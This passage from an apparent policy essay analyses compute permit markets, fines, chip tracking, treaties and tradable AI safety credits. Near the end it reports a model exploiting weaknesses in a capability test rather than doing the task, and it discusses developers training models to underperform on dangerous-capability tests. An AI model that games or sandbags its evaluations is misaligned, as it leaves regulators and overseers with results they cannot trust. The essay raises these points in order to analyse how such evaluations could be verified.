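Frontier AI would also be a very small market. Malik warned that where there are few firms, one firm's cheating can noticeably change how much the others pollute. If an audit caught Brindle, for example, Brindle might suddenly need 400 permits, which would raise the price for its rivals and make them reconsider their plans. Large participants can also manipulate the price. Malik's later paper, *Further Results on Permit Markets with Market Power and Cheating* (2001), showed that a dominant firm may hold more permits than it needs, which takes the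 extra ones off the market. Some cheating by others could then be socially useful, because it offsets the artificial shortage. This is a reason to worry about dominant developers, but hardly a reason to tolerate unpermitted training runs, since one such run could do far more harm than an overpriced permit.

Stranlund and Dhanda argued in *Endogenous Monitoring and Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System* (1999) that regulators should not monitor the firms that value permits most more closely than others, at least in a competitive market. They showed that a firm complies only if the permit price is no higher than the chance of an audit multiplied by the fine for the first small breach. This condition does not depend on the firm's own costs. Suppose one developer values the compute allowed by a permit at $10 million and another at $1.2 million, while permits cost $1 million. Both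 would gain from buying a permit, so cheating saves each of them the same $1 million. Under a fixed limit with no trading, the first developer would have a far stronger motive to break the rules.

If fines and auditing costs are the same for every firm, Stranlund and Dhanda's reasoning implies that the authority should audit every firm at the same rate. But they assume that fines can always be collected. If some developers can't pay their fines, the authority has a reason to watch poorer developers more closely, even if developers' demand for compute is still irrelevant to whom it should audit.

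Self-reporting could reduce auditing costs. In *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with a Self-Reporting Requirement*, Stranlund and Chavez designed a strategy for achieving full compliance when firms must report their own emissions, and found that the reports can save monitoring costs. Developers would still need to believe that someone might check their reports, which is hard to arrange for compute, especially when the chips are abroad.

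### Permit markets in the laboratory

Real permit markets offer few chances to test these theories, because several have had too little cheating to study. Murphy and Stranlund (2007), in *A laboratory investigation of compliance behavior under tradable emissions rights*, therefore set up markets among students at the University of Massachusetts. They ran 36 markets of eight people, with 176 participants, some of whom took part more than once. In each of 12 five-minute rounds, participants chose how much of a fictitious good to produce and bought or sold permits to produce it. They could produce more than their permits allowed, but a random audit at the end of the round might catch them, and the fine for each extra unit was higher than for the one before.

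The results below come from markets with 56 permits, seven for each participant. The last two columns give the average number of units a participant produced without a permit in each round. Prices are in experimental dollars.

| Enforcement | Chance of audit | Predicted price | Average price | Expected buyers | Expected sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70% | 8 | 7.94 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Medium, lower fines | 70% | 6–6.20 | 7.09 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
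| Medium, higher fines | 35% | 6–6.20 | 6.74 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Weak | 35% | 4 | 3.97 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

The supply of permits was the same in all four rows, but the price under strong enforcement was twice the price under weak enforcement. When Murphy and Stranlund halved the supply to 28 permits, the average price rose to 12.57 under strong enforcement and 8.11 under weak. They found no significant difference in violations between frequent audits with low fines and rarer audits with high fines, as long as the expected fine was the same.

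The theory did worse at predicting who would cheat. Stranlund and Dhanda had correctly predicted that how much participants gained from production would make no difference, but likely permit buyers broke the rules more than likely sellers. Murphy and Stranlund considered several explanations, including risk aversion and sellers' market power, and found none satisfactory. If companies behave the same way, newcomers who have to buy permits might cheat more than established AI developers who are given generous free permits. Buyers and sellers responded about equally to stricter enforcement, so Murphy and Stranlund saw no case for targeting either group.

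*Direct and market effects of enforcing emissions trading programs* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2006) measured how much the permit price weakens enforcement. Moving from weak to medium enforcement directly reduced each participant's violation by 1.66 units. But participants also bought more permits, which raised the price by $2.56, and the higher price increased each violation by about 0.31 units, leaving a net reduction of 1.35 units. The price effect cancelled 18 percent of the direct effect, much less than the 58 percent that the theory predicted. Because of the price effect, auditing one company more closely can also make its competitors cheat more, since the audited company buys permits and drives up the price.

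The two papers are not independent evidence. Their average prices are identical in all nine of the treatments they share, so the later paper appears to add nine new sessions to the 27 in the earlier one. The stakes were also small. Participants in the 2007 paper earned an average of $13.67 on top of a $7 fee. The experiments also provide little evidence about judgment-proof offenders. In a companion experiment without trading, Murphy and Stranlund dropped the data of a participant who went bankrupt after three rounds.

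### Fines in older markets

The US Acid Rain Program, under which power plants began trading sulphur dioxide allowances in the 1990s, is the standard example of strict enforcement. Plants had to fit their smokestacks with continuous monitors and send the readings to the Environmental Protection Agency. If a monitor broke down, the plant had to fill the gap with estimates that became less favourable to it the longer the failure lasted. Congress set a fine of $2,000, rising with inflation, for each ton a plant emitted beyond its allowances, and the plant also had to give up an allowance for each excess ton.

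Allowances cost around $100 in the mid-1990s. At that price, a plant caught one ton over its limit lost about $2,100 to save $100, so even a 5 percent chance of detection would have been enough to deter it, and the actual chance was close to 100 percent. Compliance was nearly perfect, which Murphy and Stranlund attribute chiefly to the monitors and their data transmission systems. They are probably right that good monitoring was important, but the high fine was introduced at the same time, so the programme's record does not show how much each contributed. The plants were also easy to punish, because a power station cannot move abroad and most owners could afford the fine.

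When the European carbon market began in 2005, the fine was €40 for each ton emitted without a permit. It rose to €100 in 2008 and has increased with inflation since 2013. Regulators also publish offenders' names, and offenders must still hand over the missing permits. That duty became important in February 2023, when the permit price briefly passed €100. If paying the fine replaced the duty, companies would save money by paying it whenever permits cost more than the fine. Because offenders owe both, a €100 fine is enough to make violations unprofitable on average at a €100 permit price, as long as the chance of detection is at least 50 percent.

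A fine cannot create a price when permits are plentiful. In 2007 European permits for the market's first phase became almost worthless, despite the €40 fine, because regulators had issued more than companies needed. Christoph acknowledges this mistake in his account of the market's early years.

American fuel-economy credits are the opposite case, in which the duty remains but the penalty is gone. Under this baseline-and-credit scheme, a carmaker earns credits when its fleet beats a federal standard. The fine for falling short had reached $17 per car sold for every tenth of a mile per gallon. Carmakers could pay the fine instead of buying credits, as some makers of luxury cars routinely did, so it capped the price of a credit. In July 2025 Congress cut the fine to zero but left the standards in place. The government soon told carmakers that they would owe nothing for model years from 2022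 onwards.

The compliance condition implies that these credits should have become nearly worthless to a company that had not already agreed to buy them. Officials still knew every carmaker's average fuel economy, but they could no longer act when it was too low.

Tesla, which makes only electric cars and so has credits to spare, reported about $2.76 billion in revenue from regulatory credits in 2024 and about $1.99 billion in 2025. The zero fine can't explain the whole drop, because Tesla's credit revenue was already 22 percent lower in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, before Congress set the fine to zero. In the second half it was 33 percent lower than a year earlier. But Tesla reports a single total for several programmes, and other rules were changing too. In June 2025 Congress revoked federal approval for California's latest zero-emission car rules, which had their own credits,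 and the European Union gave carmakers until 2027 to average out their emissions. Some buyers were also bound by earlier contracts. The figures are consistent with the theory, but measuring how much of the decline the zero fine caused would require prices for new fuel-economy credits alone.

### Fines that AI developers already face

The fines in the European Union's AI Act give an idea of the penalties legislators have been willing to impose on AI developers, although the Act does not require compute permits. Providers of general-purpose models, which include frontier models, can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

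Three percent of annual revenue is about 11 days' income. If Brindle earns $20 billion a year, the maximum fine is $600 million. That would be enough if detection were certain, since Brindle would save only $400 million by not buying its 400 missing permits. But with a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected fine is only $120 million. The authority would have to catch two out of three offenders to make buying the permits worthwhile. A ceiling tied to revenue is even weaker against a new developer that has raised billions from investors but has few customers.

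The Act also allows the Commission to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could matter more to Brindle than the fine. Brindle expects to earn $3 billion from its new model. If breaching the permit rules meant it could never release the model, a 20 percent chance of detection would cost it $600 million on average, more than the price of the missing permits. This penalty would also deter a company with little cash, because it takes away the profit that made cheating attractive. It would do much less to deter a developer that wanted the model mainly for its own research, unless the order also covered internal use.

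## Measuring compute and enforcing a cap across borders

A fine for missing permits deters developers only if the authority can find out how many permits they needed. For compute, that number would come from records that companies mostly keep for other purposes, such as billing. Brindle's planned run of 10²⁷ FLOP would leave records at every stage, but these would belong to different companies, and governments have a right to see only some of them.

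### From chip purchase to permit surrender

The run needs about 700 million chip-hours, or 290,000 chips working for 100 days. The Taiwanese company TSMC would make most of these chips, since it produces about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). TSMC, the chip's designer and the firms that assemble and distribute servers all keep order and delivery records. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends using these records to track past and future shipments. The US government can demand such records when it investigates an export, but a register tracking every chip from manufacture to disposal is still a proposal.

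The chips then go into a data centre. If each chip and its share of the cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, Brindle's fleet draws about 400 megawatts, which the electricity company meters. A regulator could use the readings to check that a cluster of the declared size exists. But Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and that nobody has published error rates for detecting training this way.

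During a training run, a cloud provider would log the chip type, hours and network traffic. If a developer owns the data centre, it keeps the only logs. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Someone must then turn chip-hours into FLOP:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. With a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second and a utilization of 40 percent, Brindle's run comes to 10²⁷ FLOP. If Brindle claimed 35 percent, it would report 8.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP and surrender 875 permits instead of 1,000, saving $125 million at $1 million a permit. An auditor could check the claim against a second estimate, which multiplies the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens (pieces of text) in its training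 data, and then by six. For a model with 2 trillion parameters trained on 83 trillion tokens, this also gives about 10²⁷ FLOP. But developers usually treat their parameter and token counts as trade secrets.

The European Union comes closest to a right to see developers' records. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can demand the model's documentation. But Ansari finds that European, American and British rules have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, without an independent technical check.

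In the last and simplest stage, Brindle submits its total and the authority cancels that many permits in its register. If the total is wrong, the authority cancels the wrong number of permits, even if the register works perfectly.

### Which operations to count

A developer rarely produces a model in a single training run. It abandons some attempts, generates artificial training data, and may train a large "teacher" model and use its outputs to train a smaller one, which is called distillation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes rules for deciding which compute to count. The example below applies them to invented figures for Brindle, with one permit for each 10²⁴ FLOP.

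| Activity | Permits' worth of compute | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 1,000 | Count |
| Failed and abandoned runs | 300 | Count |
| Training a teacher model | 400 | Count, even if the developer never releases it |
| Generating synthetic data | 100 | Count |
| Fine-tuning for better performance | 10 | Count |
| Work done only to reduce risks to society | 20 | Exempt, with a written justification |
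| Free model from an unrelated developer | Unknown | Exempt |

Brindle would need 1,810 permits under these rules and 1,000 if only the final run counted, a difference of $810 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI companies, has recommended leaving out discarded branches and repeated computations. Casper and colleagues object that developers would move work into whatever category was exempt. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported development cost of under $6 million left out the cost of the more powerful model it had learned from.

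The exemption for free models also has a gap, because a developer could publish a half-finished model and then download it. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest counting anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months, and treating formal partners as one developer. They would allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, but require an itemized report that auditors can check.

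They wrote these principles for thresholds, which trigger duties once a model passes a certain size, and some of them fit a permit market badly. Under a threshold, counting the teacher model's compute again for each model that learns from it does no harm, because the purpose is to judge each model's capability. In a permit market, Brindle would pay twice for the same computing. An authority could avoid this by requiring one permit for each 10²⁴ FLOP on any large cluster, whichever model the work served. But Christoph's scheme covers only high-stakes runs, so someone would still have to decide which work belonged to which run.

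Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for compute and spending, so that a developer who games one measure still crosses the other threshold. Human-written data, for instance, costs a lot of money but uses almost no compute. A market needs a single unit to trade, so it would lose this safeguard unless the spending threshold remained as a separate rule.

Runs split across sites are hard to measure in practice. The rules count all the compute a developer uses, wherever it uses it, but each cloud provider sees only its own part, so a customer that divides its work among several providers may look small to all of them. Somebody has to add up the parts, but rival providers have good reasons not to show each other their customer lists. A public authority could require all of them to report to it in confidence.

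### Which hardware checks are ready

Many proposals assume that chips could measure their own use. Ansari sorted 20 chip-based mechanisms into three groups. Monitoring mechanisms reveal how companies use compute, verification mechanisms confirm a developer's claims without necessarily exposing its secrets, and enforcement mechanisms prevent or punish violations. He also rated how close each was to working, and gave some two ratings because they exist in simpler and more advanced versions.

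| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready now | Cloud billing records; software that recognizes training by its usage pattern; power readings; trade data | Physical inspection | Refusing cloud access; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports |
| Near-term | Identity checks on customers; locating chips by software; chip registers | Remote checks that use existing security features | Outside limits on cluster size; control of chipmaking equipment |
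| Needs research | Tamper-resistant FLOP counters on chips | Secure enclaves for checking workloads; proofs of how a model was trained; sealed monitoring processors | Off-switches in chips; remote disabling; licences that chips enforce |
| Speculative | None | Runs that start only when several parties sign | Built-in limits on links between chips |

FLOP counters would be the most useful tool for a permit market. Nvidia's H100 chip already contains some, but they are designed for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that proper counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to get into enough data centres. He based his ratings on a review of published work, without running his own tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

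The "ready now" label also needs qualifying. Software that recognizes training has reached 95 percent accuracy on data from cooperative users, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Even without disguise, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. If 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs were training runs and the software misjudged 5 percent of both training and other jobs, it would find 19 of the 20 training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. An inspector would then have to check 68 jobs.

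Another approach monitors a data centre's cables rather than its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable that carries information between a data centre and the outside world. Each device would compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any fingerprint. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system of this kind in which auditors check a random sample of the records on computers with no outside connection.

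Random checks work because the operator must commit to its records before it knows which ones the auditor will pick. If 1 percent of the records are false, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only one record in 10,000 is false, the chance is 3 percent, but a developer can hide very little computing that way. An authority would then know the chance of detection, which it needs to set a fine.

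Counting operations does not show what a developer made with them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that figures for total training compute, or for the split between training and use, are too coarse to rule out covert development. This is a smaller problem for a permit market than for a ban on particular kinds of AI, because a permit covers only a quantity of compute.

### A fixed cap loosens as algorithms improve

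A FLOP produces more capability every year because researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with less compute, whereas a ton of sulphur dioxide does as much damage as it did ten years ago. In the best-known study, published in 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to 14 months. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that much of the gain appears only in large models, so small developers may have benefited less. Neither study covers the most recent models.

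Suppose an authority issues 10,000 permits a year, enough for ten runs of Brindle's size. If the compute needed to train a given model halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of eight in two years. A model like Brindle's then takes 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the same 10,000 permits cover 80 such models. Alternatively, Brindle could use its 1,000 permits to train a model that would have needed 8,000 two years earlier.

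To keep capability constant, the authority would have to cut the cap to 1,250 permits, a reduction of about 65 percent each year. But if the true halving time were 14 months, the right number would be about 3,050, and if it were five months, about 360. An authority that guessed wrong within this range could severely damage the industry or fail to restrain it at all. Cheaper chips are less of a problem because they lower the cost of a FLOP without changing what it can do. They would mainly raise the price of permits.

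The scheme's lower limit would also drift. If only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP need permits, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today could be trained without a permit in about 27 months. Ansari concludes that any rule tied only to training compute will need continual adjustment and, eventually, tests of what models can do. Casper and colleagues suggest revising thresholds every three to six months. The AI Act allows the Commission to change its threshold but contains no formula for doing so. Pollution regulators also tighten their caps, but they do not have to do so just to maintain the same level of protection.

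### A minimum share for outside customers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, proposed limiting the share of compute that frontier developers spend on making models more capable, rather than the amount. Its proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, says the government could require each developer to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of its compute on running models for outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities work. Developers would also have to stop training on customer data and buying data generated by other companies' AI, since otherwise the work for customers could feed back into new models.

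A share is easier to adjust than a cap in FLOP, but it does not limit the total. If Brindle doubled its chips, the compute in its 5 percent share would double too. AI Futures Project would therefore measure the capabilities of new models and raise the minimum if they improved too fast.

The proposal does not include trading, and trading would partly defeat it. Suppose Brindle and a rival each have 200,000 chips, so each may use 10,000 to improve its models. If the rival could sell its share to Brindle, Brindle could use 20,000. The total would be the same, but the most capable model would probably arrive sooner, and the rule is meant to delay that model. Christoph's permits have the same weakness, because the cap limits the industry's total but lets one developer buy most of it.

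### Private auditors and public inspectors

The minimum share works only if someone checks it. AI Futures Project would use auditors with the access of a privileged employee, who could read internal systems and check whether computing described as customer work really is. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has already had employee-level access at Anthropic. Such an auditor could determine utilization from the logs of the run, which can't be done from a cloud provider's bill. Cloud providers see less and have a reason not to report a customer, who may then move to a competitor.

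A company can send away an auditor it invited, but a public inspector can have a legal right to enter, and can combine records from companies that would never share them. AI Futures Project notes that creating a US agency with the power to compel audits might require an act of Congress. It also thinks that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh, but the law would have to provide both the penalties and the protection for whistleblowers.

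Some proposed legislation would combine private auditing with state enforcement. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft bill by the US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, under which a federal centre would license private auditors and frontier developers would have to retain one. By 20 November 2026 Trahan had released an updated bill of her own, and California had proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None of these is a permit scheme, and the auditors would mostly assess safety, but the same arrangement could work for counting FLOP. Private auditors would probably understand a training log better than officials would, but the law would still have to require developers to admit them and stop developers from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient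 one.

### Moving the run abroad

Brindle could also avoid the permits by training in a country that does not require them. If permits cost $1 million each, a run that needs 1,000 of them would be $1 billion cheaper there, enough to outweigh a good deal of extra expense and delay. The home government could demand permits for any model sold in its territory, wherever it was trained. The AI Act similarly applies to models offered in the European Union even if their developers are elsewhere. But this would not constrain a developer that does not need those customers, and inspectors have no right to enter a foreign data centre unless the host government agrees. Some governments may be willing but lack trained staff, and Christoph suggests that revenue from permit auctions could pay for auditing in emerging economies.

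The United States already limits foreign computing by controlling chip exports, in some cases through quotas. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that would have limited most countries to the equivalent of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over about three years, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

A January 2026 rule set a different kind of quota. Exporters may seek licences to sell chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China, but the total computing power of a product shipped there may not exceed half of what American customers receive. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post, lists other conditions: identity checks on buyers and their customers, certificates of physical security, and tests by an outside laboratory to confirm that the chips are no faster than reported.

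Under the quota, a chipmaker that sells a million of one model in the United States may sell up to 500,000 of them in China. It cannot sell unused quota to a competitor, so the quota has no market price. The quota grows with American sales, much as the allowances in Bornstein and Bedi's scheme grow with a company's output, so it limits China's share of chips but not the world total. A country with a permit cap would need a similar limit on chip exports, because developers abroad can use exported chips without surrendering permits.

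Smuggling shows how hard such limits are to enforce. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, about half the number Brindle needs for its run. An authority with estimates this uncertain does not know how much computing its cap has failed to cover.

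The US Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, over the diversion of servers to China. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that the conspirators set out dummy machines for inspectors to count. The indictment did not name Super Micro as a defendant. If the allegation is true, it also counts against relying too much on the one verification method that Ansari rates as ready, because inspectors need to check that the chips work as well as count the machines.

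Congress may tighten its controls on chip exports. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported in the summer of 2026 that three bills on these exports were likely to go into the Senate's defence bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says he thinks majorities in both parties would support action against smuggling.

### Treaties that nobody can enforce from above

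If several countries adopted a common cap, Brindle would have fewer places to go. But no court can send officers to seize a government's property when that government breaks a climate or AI treaty, so the member countries have to enforce the treaty themselves, much as the grain traders enforced the rules of their exchanges.

The economist Scott Barrett studied when a treaty can hold without outside enforcement in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). His test was whether any member would gain by leaving, once the others had adjusted to its departure. In a simple version of the model, ten identical countries each choose how much to restrain themselves. Each unit of restraint is worth 1 to each of the ten countries, and providing q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone provides one unit. Treaty members take account of the benefits to one another, so each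 member of a four-country treaty provides four units.

| Countries in the treaty | Each member's payoff | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

Each country gets 9.5 with no treaty and would get far more in a treaty of ten. But a country that left the treaty of ten would still benefit from the restraint of the other nine while providing only one unit itself. Only treaties of two or three hold together. Barrett concluded that, in general, a self-enforcing treaty with many members tends to achieve little more than the countries would have achieved separately.

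AI may be an easier case because so few countries matter. If the United States and China were the only two countries in Barrett's model, each would get 2 by cooperating and 1.5 if either left, so the treaty would hold. This assumes each can see what the other is doing. If China kept its promise while the United States secretly provided one unit instead of two, the United States would get 2.5. Countries in the model also gain nothing from being ahead of each other, but a government that expected a decisive advantage from the best AI would have a much stronger reason to leave.

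Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when compliance became expensive. It had promised to keep its average emissions between 2008 and 2012 at 6 percent below their 1990 level, and by 2011 they were far above that. Under the protocol, a country that overshot would lose 1.3 tons from its next allowance for every excess ton. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, and said that buying enough credits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect a year later, as the protocol allowed. The penalty could not stop Canada because it applied only to a future allowance, which a country that left would not need. Brindle has no similar right to withdraw from a national law.

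### The mutual off-switch in *AI 2040*

A treaty could instead require each side to put something at risk in advance. *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes such an arrangement, which it calls Plan A. The United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the development of superintelligence and accept "mutually assured compute destruction", meaning each can destroy the other's AI computing if the deal collapses. According to Astral Codex Ten, the chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either government halt their work at any time, with cruder switches used until the software is ready. Unlike Kyoto's penalty, this one would not need the offender's cooperation.

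The two governments would first have to find the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that sales records and similar evidence could locate 98.5 percent of them. Both countries would then move the chips to licensed data centres, and each could send auditors to the other's sites. If the world had 20 million AI chips, the remaining 1.5 percent would be 300,000, slightly more than Brindle needs, although their owners would have to bring them together without anyone noticing.

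Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring equipment to take one to two years, much less than the time Ansari allows for new chips. The blog's author has recommended grants to organizations building it, so he knows the work but is not impartial. Both estimates may be right, because equipment can be added to a data centre without waiting for companies to replace their chips. Ansari considers remote disabling technically possible after more research but politically speculative, because few governments want a foreign power to be able to switch off their computers.

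Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the threat to data centres could make a crisis worse. A government with missiles on submarines can wait because they would survive a first strike. Exposed data centres would not, so a government that feared losing them might strike first or act on a false alarm. His objection is strongest against physical destruction. A reversible halt would make a false alarm less harmful, but it would also be a weaker deterrent.

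Under Plan A, proposed by Larsen and colleagues, companies would bid for permits to build computing capacity and robots. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which the member countries cap their production of robots and compute at four times the previous year's, and robot permits sell for about $200,000 each by 2032. Rodriguez and Cox describe the limit on compute as one doubling a year. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, compute that grew fourfold in a year would do the work of 11 times the original amount, and compute that doubled would do the work of almost six times the original amount, so Plan A also needs a limit on capabilities.

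According to the review, dividing the caps is likely to be the hardest part to negotiate. Equal limits per person would reduce China's lead over the United States in robots, while limits based on existing numbers would preserve it, and there is no obvious compromise between them. A national legislature can settle this kind of dispute by a vote, but both countries would have to agree to a treaty.

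Plan A does not restrict phones and laptops at first. According to Astral Codex Ten, training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, linked together, and nobody could organize that in secret. At current growth rates, production of consumer hardware would not reach about twice its present level until the mid-2030s. If it seemed likely to reach that level, Plan A suggests a cap-and-trade scheme for ordinary chips, a redesign that makes them useless for training AI, or a cap on ordinary chips combined with unlimited production of redesigned ones. Buyers would pay more for a laptop but would not need a licence to own one.

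## Certifying safety for tradable credits

Training runs are difficult to measure, but compute at least has an agreed unit, the FLOP, whereas safety does not. Anyone setting up a market in safety credits would therefore first have to decide what each credit certifies. No one seems to have fully worked out a scheme for such a market. The nearest proposals are tax credits for safety research and the risk multiplier in Christoph's permit scheme, which would let developers with good safeguards surrender fewer compute permits.

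### What a credit could certify

A credit could certify a test result, such as how often outsiders can get a model to help with a forbidden task. Test results are close to what the public cares about, but a test covers only the dangers its designers thought of.

A certifier could instead verify how much money or compute a developer spent on safety. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025) proposes adapting existing research tax credits to reward work on AI safety, and raising taxes on companies that fall short. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* also favours tax credits, along with government purchasing that rewards systems verified as safe. Spending is easier to check than safety, but a developer can spend $100 million on safety research and learn nothing useful.

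A third option is to certify a practice, such as having a review board that can stop a release. An auditor can find out whether the board exists and whether managers overrule it. But the answer is usually yes or no, and a baseline-and-credit scheme requires measuring how far each developer is above or below the baseline.

Companies could buy any of these certificates without a law requiring it. Tomei and colleagues describe uncertainty about AI risks as a major barrier to companies adopting AI, so a bank might pay extra for a model that has passed a respected test. But the bank wants its own model to be safe, so it gains nothing from a credit that another model earned. Once a credit can be sold separately from the model, its most likely buyers are developers that a regulator requires to hold credits. A few companies might also buy credits to look responsible, as many do with carbon offsets.

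### From baseline to sale

Christoph does not say how large the risk multiplier should be, so the numbers in this example are invented. The baseline is again five successful attacks in a thousand attempts. A developer needs 10 percent more permits for its run for each successful attack above five, and 10 percent fewer for each one below five.

An independent evaluator tests Brindle's model and gets two successes. Brindle's run, which would normally need 1,000 permits, now needs 700. To make this saving tradable, the regulator could issue Brindle 300 safety credits in return for surrendering all 1,000 permits. A fictional rival, Marlow, has trained a model of the same size that allows eight successes, so Marlow needs 1,300 permits. The regulator lets it cover the extra 300 with safety credits. Permits cost $1 million each, so Marlow will not pay more than that for a credit. If they agree on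 $800,000 per credit, Marlow pays Brindle $240 million.

This trade could make sense. Suppose Marlow would have to spend $400 million to bring its model down to five successes, while Brindle spent $100 million to get from five to two. The average is five whether Marlow fixes its model or Brindle improves its own and sells the credits, but the second option costs $300 million less.

### Why safety is harder to count than gas

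A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, because the gas mixes in the atmosphere, so a carbon market can let one factory emit more if another emits less. The risks from different AI models do not average out in this way. A criminal who wants help with a forbidden task can choose Marlow's model and succeed eight times in a thousand, however safe Brindle's model is. If each developer had to meet the standard itself, the criminal would succeed at most five times in a thousand.

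Models can also be dangerous in different ways. A model might usually refuse to write malicious software but often explain how to grow a pathogen. To cover both dangers with a single credit, a regulator would have to decide how much weight to give each. It could issue separate credits for each danger, but then the few frontier developers would be trading in several tiny markets.

Credits could in principle be denominated in risk itself. AI Futures Project considers a rule under which each frontier developer would have to keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below, for example, 1 percent a month, as measured by a weighted average of several outside assessors' estimates. The proposal does not involve trading, but it supplies a unit that covers every danger. However, there is no record of past catastrophes to check the estimates against. If one competent assessor put Brindle's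 risk at 0.5 percent and another put it at 2 percent, Brindle could sell credits under the first estimate but would have to buy them under the second. AI Futures Project thinks the rule would be ideal if governments ran it well, but warns that the assessments are subjective and that companies would press the assessors to find little risk.

Luck can affect the result of even a simple test. A model that allows five successes per thousand attempts on average has a 12 percent chance of allowing two or fewer in a single test of a thousand attempts. If its developer could take the test five times and submit the best result, it would have a 48 percent chance of earning 300 credits for a model that was no better than the baseline. An evaluator can reduce the effect of luck by making more attempts, and can forbid retakes. But it also has to stop the developer from training the model on the test questions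 or practising on similar tests in private.

A model can make its own test results unreliable by cheating. In June 2026 METR published estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited weaknesses in a test instead of doing the task. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if this cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust.

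A time horizon measures capability, but a regulator could easily use one to decide how many credits a developer owes. If the regulator required one credit for each hour of time horizon above ten, at $800,000 a credit, OpenAI would owe about $1 million under one scoring rule and more than $208 million under the other. Regulators already have to guard against a power plant's owner tampering with a smokestack monitor, but with AI they would also have to guard against the model, which can find a way around its own test even if the developer is honest.

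Developers could also cheat. AI Futures Project worries that companies might train models to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, but thinks auditors could probably detect this in two ways. They could give the model extra training on the relevant tasks and check whether its score jumped, and they could have AI auditors search the company's research for signs of such training. Both methods require far more access than an evaluator normally gets.

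Even a perfect test could not establish additionality, meaning that the safety improvement would not have happened without the credits. Suppose Brindle had already fixed its model for a large customer. Without trading, Brindle's model would still allow two successes, and Marlow would have to reduce its own from eight to five. With trading, Brindle collects $240 million for work it had already done and Marlow's model stays at eight, so the public is less safe.

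The regulator could reduce this problem by setting the baseline at the level the best developers already reach. Brindle would then have few credits to sell until it improved further. But developers improve their safeguards for many reasons, so the regulator would have to keep guessing what they would have done without the credits.

### Publishing safety work instead of classifying it

Credits for safety spending are also hard to certify because the same research often makes a model both safer and more useful. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, could count as safety work or as product improvement. A developer knows much more about its research than a regulator does and would naturally describe as much of it as possible as safety work.

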